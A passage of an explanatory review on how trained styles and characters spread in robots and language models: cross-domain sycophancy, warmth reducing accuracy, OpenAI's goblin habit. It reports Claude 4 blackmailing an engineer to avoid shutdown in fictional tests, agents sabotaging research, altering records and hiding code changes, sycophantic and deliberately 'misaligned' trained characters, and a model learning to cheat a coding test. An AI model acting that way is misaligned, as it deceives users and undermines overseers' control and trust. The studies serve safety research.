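Matching movements to contexts explains only some of the gain. When the researchers shuffled the weights so that they no longer fitted the context, the policy learned dribbling more slowly but still reached a competitive score. They also didn't measure movement quality directly, so higher task scores don't show that the characters kept their human style. The method can't supply a relevant movement missing from the recordings.

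With the score-matching prior, the original model stays frozen and only the small additional network learns during the new task. This resembles the small correction to a preference model in *FLoRA*, except that the network learns from success at the task rather than from people's comparisons.

How often a movement appears in a set of recordings can distort a prior learned from them. When Mo and colleagues included 20 copies of every walking clip, the score on the location task fell by 11.5% with the ordinary adversarial prior and by 1.9% with the context-aware one. The copies added no information about how people walk, but they made walking look more typical. Preferences are less prone to this error because a viewer comparing a walk with a run judges them directly, however common each is. A preference model would still be less accurate on movements that rarely appeared in its training videos.

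### Applying the style to part of the body

Style and task may conflict in only one part of the body, as when a robot needs its arms for a job but could still walk normally. The flow-matching prior produces a complete reference movement, so the designer can separate style from task by choosing which joints to compare with it. Cheng and colleagues tested this with a robot that walked to goals in 14 styles. The table shows the Fréchet distance for each half of the body.

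| Style reward covers | Lower body | Upper body |
|---|---|---|
| Whole body | 6.3 | 16.7 |
| Lower body only | 9.0 | 735 |
| Upper body only | 112 | 17.5 |

The robot reached every goal in all three conditions, and the half of its body covered by the style reward stayed about as close to the recordings as before. The other half moved in whatever way suited the task. Rewarding human-like leg movement did not make the arms move like a human's, so a designer who leaves the arms out of the style reward leaves their movement to the task.

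Mu and colleagues combined two styles by taking the model's noise estimates for the upper body from the aeroplane style and those for the lower body from a style with high knees. The character then reached its targets with its arms spread and its knees high, a combination that appeared in none of the recordings. A partial style reward would be most useful when the arms have their own task, such as holding a box, but neither experiment tested this.

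## Does a character trained into a language model in one domain appear in others?

A language model's character shows in its wording and its advice. Users may ask about anything from a rash to a leaking tap, so developers want a character to carry over to topics its training did not cover. If an unwanted trait gets into the training data, they also need to know how far it will spread.

### How developers train a character

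AI companies shape the characters of their assistants but have not published their full methods. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, released the first open version. They gave each of three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) 11 different characters. These were sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic (flattering and always in agreement), mathematical, poetic, loving, devoted to the flourishing of humanity, and "misaligned", which hides harm in advice that looks helpful. The training has three stages:

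1. The researchers write a constitution, a list of about ten statements in the first person. In one of the humorous character's statements, the assistant describes itself as willing to tease people gently.
2. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, receives the constitution as an instruction and answers a set of questions in character. The small model answers the same questions without the constitution. Training treats the larger model's answer as the preferred one in every pair.
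3. The small model writes descriptions of itself and holds conversations with a copy of itself. It then learns from 12,000 of these texts by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example texts.

The second stage uses preferences, although they come from the constitution and not from people's choices. Its method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no separate preference model. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, π₀ · exp(r/β)/Z, also works in reverse. Any policy π is the best one for the score

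r = β · log(π/π₀) + constant

The constant is the same for two answers to the same question, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. DPO adjusts the policy directly until these scores predict the preferences. Maiya and colleagues set β to 0.1. If training makes each of the 100 words in a sarcastic answer 10% more likely and leaves the plain answer's probability unchanged, the sarcastic answer's score rises by 0.1 × 100 × ln 1.1, or 0.95, and its predicted chance of being preferred rises from 50% to 72%.

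A model's description of its own character is weak evidence of how it behaves, so the researchers measured its choices. They told the model to choose one of two traits to adopt, such as pedantic or supportive, and to answer an ordinary user's question without saying which it had chosen. GLM 4.5 Air then judged which trait the answer showed. From 25,000 such choices, the researchers calculated an Elo rating for each of about 150 traits.

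The constitutions list only desired traits, but the ratings of opposite traits fell too. For example, Llama chose arrogance less often after training on the loving constitution. Training on that constitution also raised the average correlation between the three models' trait rankings from 0.44 to 0.87. So the models learned more than the ten statements, although using the same model as teacher and judge may have exaggerated the effect.

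A model can also act out a character because it is prompted to. Maiya and colleagues compared their training method with prompting and with activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the network's internal activity while it writes. They asked 500 questions and added instructions to drop any role-play and answer naturally. A separate network tried to identify the character behind each answer. Prompted characters often disappeared. Steered characters lasted well in Llama and Gemma but not in Qwen, and trained characters lasted best on average.

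In another test, the original model wrote the first answer in a conversation and the trained model continued it. In this test, the third stage of training raised the network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on a scale of 0 to 1, from 0.79 to 0.95 for Llama, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma.

Except for the misaligned one, the characters the researchers checked lowered scores only slightly on most tests of general ability. An exception is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Qwen's score fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving character and to 47.9% with the character devoted to human flourishing.

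All these tests used new questions but not new domains, because the training questions already covered a broad mix of topics. To find out whether a character carries over between domains, researchers have to train it in one and look for it in another.

### A line that connects two domains

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) tested this with two unwanted traits, using supervised fine-tuning on example answers instead of preferences. They trained some models to give unsafe advice about either medicine or extreme sports. In one training example, a beginner asks which skateboard tricks to try, and the answer recommends large flights of stairs and no protective gear. They trained other models to be sycophantic on legal or medical questions. They then measured how often each trait appeared in answers on other topics, such as cooking, home repairs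 or finance.

The rate in the new domain follows from the rate in the training domain by a simple formula, once a probit transform has converted both. The probit of a rate p, written Φ⁻¹(p), is the point on a standard bell curve that has a fraction p of the area to its left. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. This stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, where rates have little room to move. The relationship is then roughly a straight line:

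Φ⁻¹(p_new) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

For models trained on medical advice and tested on home repairs, the slope b ranged from 0.56 to 0.70, depending on who judged the answers and how. The table uses b = 0.6 and an invented intercept, a = −0.5.

| Unsafe answers on medicine | Probit | 0.6 × probit − 0.5 | Predicted unsafe answers on home repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | −1 | −1.1 | 14% |
| 50% | 0 | −0.5 | 31% |
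| 84% | 1 | 0.1 | 54% |
| 98% | 2 | 0.7 | 76% |

Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Falcon Mamba families. They varied the learning rate (the size of each training step) from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻², so some models barely picked up the trait and others showed it in nearly every answer. For each pair of domains, the results from all five models fell close to one line. R², the share of the variation the line accounts for, was at least 0.9 in all 14 pairs of the main analysis.

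A developer would want to apply the line to a model that wasn't used to fit it. The researchers tested this by fitting the line to four models and predicting the fifth. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the predictions were worse than the fifth model's own average.

The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits, so if the predicted rate was 54%, the actual rate could easily be 44% or 64%. R² can differ even when the errors are similar, because it also depends on how much the rates vary.

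The rates depend heavily on the definition of "unsafe". The researchers had about 547,000 answers judged under two sets of instructions. Under their own set, 25.4% of the answers were judged unsafe, compared with only 4.3% under a set from earlier research. The relationship between domains was roughly linear under both sets, with similar slopes, so it is more reliable than any single rate.

The slope also depends on the two domains, much as the exponent relating speed to curvature depends on the shape a person draws. The minimum-jerk model predicts that exponent from the shape alone, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues had to measure the slope for each pair of domains. Their line can help predict how the next model will behave on home repairs, but not how it will behave in a domain that nobody has tested.

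### Why some traits spread further

Sycophancy carried over almost completely. Its line was close to p_new = p_trained, so a model that flattered users in 80% of its legal answers would also flatter them in about 80% of its financial answers. Unsafe advice generally carried over less. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar difference among models fine-tuned on one domain and tested on others, including health, careers and car maintenance. Sycophancy and confident fabrication were strong in the new domains, while an "evil" character was weaker.

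Sycophancy might spread so easily because agreeing with someone requires no knowledge of the topic. The data may also contribute. In Mukherjee and colleagues' legal and medical examples, a user gives a name and then states a mistaken belief. The test questions came from the same collection, and if they have the same form, a model could learn to agree whenever it sees that form, whatever the topic. Most of the test questions for unsafe advice, however, came from a different source than the training questions.

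Common training settings had little effect on how far a trait spread. A lower learning rate or a shorter training run mostly moved a model down the same line, so it showed less of the trait in both domains. In the model the researchers examined most closely, weight decay, which discourages large weights, changed the slope by at most 0.13. Restricting the update to thin matrices, as in the small correction to a robot's preference model, also changed it by at most 0.13.

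Choosing which layers to train had a larger effect. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and these models have between 28 and 64. The slope from medicine to home repairs was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Training only the last three also gave the lower slope in all ten pairs of domains for unsafe advice.

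A lower slope does not guarantee a lower rate of unsafe answers in new domains, because the intercept can change too. The researchers therefore also compared pairs of models whose rates in the training domain were within two percentage points of each other. When both models gave unsafe answers at least half the time in that domain, training the last layers instead of the first lowered the rate in new domains by a median of 28 percentage points. Across all matched pairs, including many in which the models had hardly learned the trait, the median difference was 2 points.

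A developer who wants a character to spread could reasonably try training the early layers instead. But Mukherjee and colleagues tested only traits that developers don't want, and for sycophancy the choice of layers made almost no difference. They also tested only answers to questions, not tasks in which a model takes actions. A wanted trait learned from preferences could spread differently.

### Do the patterns hold from one model to another?

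The line compares one overall rate with another, and more detailed patterns may not hold as well across models. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied simulated people described in a prompt, such as someone who likes taking risks, rather than a character trained into the model. They changed one of 57 attributes at a time and measured how far this shifted the model's choice between two answers.

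They then looked at how training changes these effects. In OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning strengthened most effects but weakened those of gender. A single multiplier can't describe a change like this, so each attribute needs its own. In an invented example, changing the person's attitude to risk shifts the odds by 1 unit before training and 2 after, a multiplier of 2, while changing their gender shifts the odds by 0.4 before and 0.2 after, a multiplier of 0.5.

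Zhou and colleagues conclude that persona effects can be "predictable without being portable". Separate multipliers predicted answers to new questions better than a single multiplier in six of seven models, although the evidence was strong in only two. Multipliers taken from one model and rescaled for another predicted worse than a single multiplier in 40 of 42 cases. A more flexible adjustment removed the significant losses but brought no significant benefit. Rewording the prompt also made old multipliers less useful.

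They also studied three models that went through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, a form of preference training. Multiplying all the existing effects by a single number described the change from DPO much better than the change from supervised fine-tuning. It left 22 to 31% of the error that would come from assuming no change, compared with 63 to 97% for supervised fine-tuning. DPO therefore mostly strengthened or weakened existing effects together. Small changes are easier to describe this way, but in OLMo-3 the two steps changed the effects by similar amounts.

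Different characters might still share some of the same internal mechanisms. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had models choose between pairs of tasks and scored how much each model favoured each task. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal activity, to predict these scores for the default assistant.

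The researchers applied a probe of this kind, trained on the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, to the characters that Maiya and colleagues had trained into the same model. For all 11 characters tested, the probe predicted the character's preferences better than the original model's preferences did. The misaligned character's preferences were slightly negatively correlated with the original model's (−0.14) but positively correlated with the probe's predictions (0.25). This suggests that the characters rank tasks differently while reusing part of the same internal scale.

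In a much larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, a probe trained on the default assistant could not predict the preferences of a version fine-tuned to be sadistic, and a probe trained on the sadistic version could not predict the default assistant's. A developer therefore can't assume that a measure of character developed on one version of a model will work on another.

### From conversation to agent work

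Language models increasingly work as agents, which use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour in conversation may not carry over to agent tasks. It cites an experiment in which ordinary preference training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) measures traits from agents' actions, because questionnaires and interviews capture only how a model responds to prompts.

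In fictional scenarios, Anthropic's model Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace this mainly to a gap in its training, since nearly all the data meant to make it helpful, honest and harmless came from chat and contained no tool use.

The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of additional examples. The table shows how often it then acted harmfully, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

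| Additional training | Amount of text | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Agent scenarios like the tests, with harmless actions | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with answers more likely to discuss ethics and values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of these | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Chats advising users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

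The last row is strong evidence that a disposition can carry over from chat to agent work. Claude was trained on chats in which it advised users facing a dilemma, then tested on tasks in which it faced the dilemma itself and could act on it. Training on these chats also worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the tests.

The effect depended on the quality of the advice in the chats. In the last step of preparing them, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution. Without this step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, so chat training alone does not produce the effect.

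Demonstrations of harmless actions can fit several rules, and an explanation helps narrow down which one the model should learn. Comparisons of full cups were ambiguous in the same way, because they didn't show whether viewers disliked speed or spills. The researchers give a similar account, and suggest that without enough guidance a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including stories about dangerous AI.

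One of their tests supports this, because Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Its trained character was partly tied to the name, much as people's correction for a robot's force was partly tied to the robot. The researchers also made the standing instructions more varied in some of Claude's chat-based training and added descriptions of tools irrelevant to the user's request. Together, these changes substantially reduced harmful actions in the agent tests, perhaps because they made the training more like agent work.

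Models can also be trained on explanations before they are trained on examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about the values they should have. Two models with identical fine-tuning afterwards could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on.

These improvements do not cover everything an agent might do. After the blackmail results improved, Anthropic reported further failures in simulated deployments, including agents that altered records or hid a change to code.

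Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tested a more precisely defined trait. They wanted agents that dislike risk because such an agent might accept a modest, certain payment over a small chance of seizing far more. Their target values an amount of x dollars at

u(x) = −exp(−0.01x)

Under this formula, a coin flip for $100 or nothing is worth a certain $38, so the agent should take a certain $40 instead. A 75% chance of $600 is worth a certain $138, so the agent should choose that gamble over a certain $5. An agent that always avoids risk would also fail.

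The researchers wrote 12 constitutions that describe this attitude. A copy of the model with a constitution in its instructions acted as the teacher, and training reduced the KL divergence between the model and this teacher. The teacher took the place of π₀, and the training used no preferences between answers. The training prompts described open-ended situations, such as decisions about personal finance or charity, and did not include the menus of numbered odds used in the main test.

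The researchers compared this method with training directly on such menus. They then changed the format, for example by having the model act through a tool, replacing numbers with words such as "likely", or hiding the decision inside a longer piece of work. In two Qwen models, the best of the 12 character-trained versions chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46 to 57% for the models trained on menus. In two Gemma models, training on menus worked as well or better.

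This is encouraging but limited evidence for transfer to agent work. Some of the training situations already described agents, and the scores average the tool test with tests of three other format changes. A single tool call is also much simpler than a long task, and taking the best of 12 versions overstates how well the method works. On the main test, the average character-trained Gemma model came close to its teacher, but the Qwen models improved much less.

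The wording of the constitution mattered in all four models. Statements such as "I am risk-averse" produced more of the intended choices than procedures for particular situations did, and adding worked examples usually made the intended choices less frequent. The character also made all four models more inclined to favour immediate rewards over later ones, a preference nobody had meant to train.

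## When does a trained style do harm outside the setting it was trained for?

Unintended effects of training, like the risk-averse models' preference for immediate rewards, can come from the style itself or from something that happened to accompany it in training. An example of each was published in April 2026. Models that had learned to be warm gave more wrong answers, and a reward for playful language led ChatGPT to mention goblins.

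### Warmer models made more mistakes

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations containing 3,667 answers. They told GPT-4o to rewrite each answer as if the user's closest friend were speaking, without changing the facts. They then trained five models on these warmer answers using supervised fine-tuning, so the training involved no preferences.

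On four sets of questions with clear answers, the warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The estimated average increase, allowing for differences between models and tests, was 7.4 points. Errors rose by about 60% on average relative to each test's original error rate.

The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user also said something sad, such as that nothing seemed to be going right. It was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, but only 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. In one example, a user said they were feeling down and thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected them, while the warm one sympathised and agreed.

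The abstract gives a larger increase, 10 to 30 points, without stating which conditions it covers. An appendix to the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), helps to explain this figure. The table shows how many percentage points each model's error rate rose, averaged over the four tests.

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | Mistaken user | Sad and mistaken user |
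|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

Only Mistral-Small's increase was above 10 points on plain questions, but four of the five models' increases were above 10 when the user was both sad and mistaken. The range of 10 to 30 points therefore fits the harder conditions; the average increase on plain questions was 7.4 points. A press release by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) gave only the top of the range, "up to 30% less accurate". The user's sadness widened the gap for Qwen-32B and both Llama models but narrowed it for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o.

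### Was warmth the cause?

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever style it teaches, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8B's general-knowledge score fell by 8.6 points. The warm models' answers were shorter, but controlling for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

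In the most informative control, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o were trained on the same conversations with answers in a cold style, which was direct, brief and emotionally neutral. The effect on error rates ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13. According to the preprint, GPT-4o produced the cold answers by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Any factual mistakes introduced when the answers were made warm would therefore probably have affected both sets.

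However, a direct style might itself improve accuracy and so hide damage from the fine-tuning. Llama-70B's error rate on plain questions fell by 7 points after cold training. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added a more neutral control that keeps the tone of the answers unchanged. They fine-tuned three models with 8 billion parameters each on conversations from the same collection.

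Accuracy fell after training on the original answers, by an average of 7 points on common misconceptions, 7 on trivia and 5 on medicine. After training on warm answers, it fell by 6, 7 and 5 points. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause was the mismatch between the training conversations and the tests, not warmth.

This is a serious objection, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations and only small models, which fine-tuning may damage more easily. Nobody has yet run the neutral control on the larger models that cold training left unharmed. Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test also had little room to show an effect, because Llama gave the sycophantic answer 96% of the time before any training.

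Shi and colleagues then trained models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. Every answer was warm in one version of the data, while in the other the tone matched the task: direct for mathematics, logic and law, firm when correcting a user's mistake, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support. Even the models trained to be warm everywhere lost no more than 3 points on trivia, misconceptions or medical exam questions.

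The results for honesty were less reassuring. The table shows how often each model was honest in a test of whether it contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure.

| Model and training data | Before training | Tone unchanged | Warm everywhere | Tone matched to the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, chat logs | 50% | 34% | 42% | 70% |
| Qwen3, chat logs | 31% | 63% | 65% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1, chat logs | 68% | 42% | 57% | 72% |
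| Llama, examples like the tests | 50% | – | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3, examples like the tests | 31% | – | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1, examples like the tests | 68% | – | 55% | 62% |

Models trained with uniform warmth were less honest than those trained with matched tone in all six comparisons, although they were more honest than models trained on the unchanged chat logs. The test has only 125 questions, so a difference of 8 points is ten answers. Still, the pattern suggests that where a model is trained to be warm matters, as well as which data it is trained on.

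Training these models to match the tone of the chat logs also made them score lower for empathy on counselling questions than before, even though they were supposed to be warm when giving emotional support.

### Why comfort can conflict with correction

Most questions can be answered correctly in many ways, so an answer can usually be both warm and right. A model can sympathise with someone's bad day and still tell them that the Earth is round. But people often avoid contradicting someone who is upset, and language models learn from what people write. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that training for warmth may strengthen this habit along with the friendly wording.

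*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning* offers a geometric version of this idea for harmful requests. In full, *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats warmth and compliance as two directions in a model's internal activity. If θ is the angle between them, a shift of size d towards warmth also moves the model towards compliance by

d · cos θ

In a hypothetical example, a shift of 5 units raises compliance by 3 units if cos θ is 0.6, but by only 0.5 if it is 0.1. The paper's own training method made models both warmer and safer, so a model can become warmer without becoming more compliant. But the overlap was already low in two of the four models before training, so it may not explain all the harm from ordinary warmth training.

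Preference training could create the same conflict if people reward a comforting answer over a correct one. The closest test so far is a small experiment in which Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on another language model's empathy ratings rather than people's choices. In a single training run, the model's counselling score rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, while its trivia and honesty scores each fell by about 6 points and its mathematics score stayed the same.

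Preference data can also teach a model to flatter users on a particular topic. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) found that a broad mix of training data, including preference data, taught Llama-3.1-8B to be sycophantic about physics. The paper suggests that such habits may be hard to remove on their own because they are correlated with other things the model learns.

### How the goblins spread

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company later traced this to "Nerdy", a personality users could select. For this personality, OpenAI instructed the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor and rewarded that style during reinforcement learning.

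OpenAI compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't contain these words. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with these words higher. Creature metaphors are one way to be playful, so the reward favoured them although nobody had asked for them. Playfulness and creature metaphors occurred together, as speed and spills did in the videos of the robot with the cup.

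The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Yet during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. Both findings can be true because equal proportional increases leave the ratio unchanged. For example, if mentions per 10,000 responses doubled from 78 to 156 with Nerdy and from 1 to 2 without it, they would still be 78 times as common with Nerdy.

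OpenAI gives two reasons for the spread. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a habit stays in the setting where it earned a reward. Developers may also reuse a model's answers as training data, which creates a loop:

1. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins.
2. The model mentions goblins more often in the answers it produces during training.
3. Developers use some of these answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
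4. The model becomes more likely to mention goblins, and its next answers contain more of them.

A slight bias can build up over repeated rounds of training. In an invented example, mentioning a goblin raises an answer's reward by 0.05, and the KL penalty has a strength β of 0.1. The best policy then multiplies the odds of a mention by exp(0.05/0.1), or about 1.65. If the next model learns from these answers and then trains on the same reward, the odds are multiplied by 1.65 again. After four rounds they are 7.4 times their original level. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because it penalises distance from the model that began each round rather than from the original model.

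OpenAI found many examples with creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It did not report an experiment that removed only the reused answers, so it is uncertain how much the loop contributed.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, so retiring Nerdy was not enough to stop the habit.

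As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, that bans mentions of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" (The Decoder, *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*). The instruction suppresses the words but leaves the learned habit in place. Filtering also works only for words that someone has noticed. OpenAI's search found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also habitual, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

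### Keeping a habit in its setting

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, reproduced the problem under controlled conditions. They used supervised fine-tuning instead of a reward to teach Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B four habits, including mentioning goblins, with each of 15 standing instructions. For each trained model, they measured how much more often the habit appeared under the training instruction than under others.

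Habits spread further when the training instruction put the model in a state closer to its default. Zhao and colleagues measured the distance between the two states from the network's internal activity before training. Averaged over the four habits, the correlation between this distance and how closely a habit stayed in its setting was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. They caution that the distance predicts only which instructions will confine a habit more, not how far it will spread.

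When Qwen learned the habit of mentioning goblins under the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned them in 56% of answers with that instruction and 39% of answers with other instructions. When it learned the habit under an instruction to be a playful mentor, the gap was about 62 percentage points. This makes it more plausible that reused data helped the habit spread beyond the Nerdy instructions, since reused answers need not keep those instructions. But a spread as small as one mention in thousands of responses would barely change a gap measured in percentage points.

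To confine the habit, Zhao and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

loss = L_task + KL(π₀ ‖ π), measured under the default instruction

Here L_task measures how poorly the model reproduces the examples, and π₀ is the model before training. The penalty discourages changes to the model's default behaviour but not to its behaviour under the training instruction. With the penalty, Qwen mentioned goblins in 61% of answers under the training instruction and 4.5% under other instructions.

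The researchers also used a similar penalty throughout reinforcement learning on coding problems with a test that could be cheated. Qwen3-4B never cheated before this training. Without the penalty, it learned to cheat in 42 to 55% of answers, depending on the instruction. With the penalty, it almost never cheated, even under the training instruction. This is ideal when the unwanted behaviour is cheating, but the penalty might also keep a model from learning a playful personality in the one setting where a developer wants it.

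### Conflicts and leaks need different remedies

Limiting warm models to settings that suit them, such as companionship apps, would not solve the problem that Ibrahim and colleagues describe, because the users of those apps are especially likely to be sad. The goblin metaphors, by contrast, suited the Nerdy personality and became a nuisance elsewhere, but they didn't make correct answers wrong.

The two problems also show up in different tests. In several models, warmth did the most damage when users were sad or mistaken, so a developer has to test situations where style and task conflict. Accuracy scores would probably not reveal the goblins, which OpenAI found by counting words and comparing answers to the same task. The line that predicts how far a trait will spread from one domain to another can't show whether the trait will do harm there.

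The warmth study suggests asking people about warmth and correctness separately when training a preference model, so that a wrong answer isn't preferred only for its comforting tone. Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding both together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist might offer.

OpenAI doesn't say whether people's choices shaped the Nerdy reward in the goblin case, but a score learned from choices between playful and dull answers could pick up the same bias. Detecting this bias calls for a different check. Developers can score pairs of equally playful answers that differ only in one word, but they have to suspect that word first.

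### When spread is the aim

Developers sometimes want what a model learns to carry over to other settings. Honesty would be of little use if a model showed it only in the conversations it was trained on. Claude's developers valued training on advice about ethical dilemmas because it also affected Claude's behaviour in agent work.

Shi and colleagues' results give some evidence that honesty can carry over to new settings. They trained models on matched-tone chat logs, which included firm corrections of users' mistakes but did not come from the honesty test. These models were honest 5 to 36 percentage points more often than models trained on the same conversations with the tone unchanged. But the study wasn't designed to isolate honesty, and the other changes in tone may have contributed.

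Zhao and colleagues' findings suggest that a developer who wants a model to be honest everywhere should train honesty under the default instruction, or under one that puts the model in a similar state. In one experiment, they taught a model to answer in its default way under the playful-mentor instruction, then trained it to be sycophantic under that same instruction. The gap between the training setting and others fell from 26 points to 5.6. Honesty might spread similarly, but it was not one of the four habits they tested.
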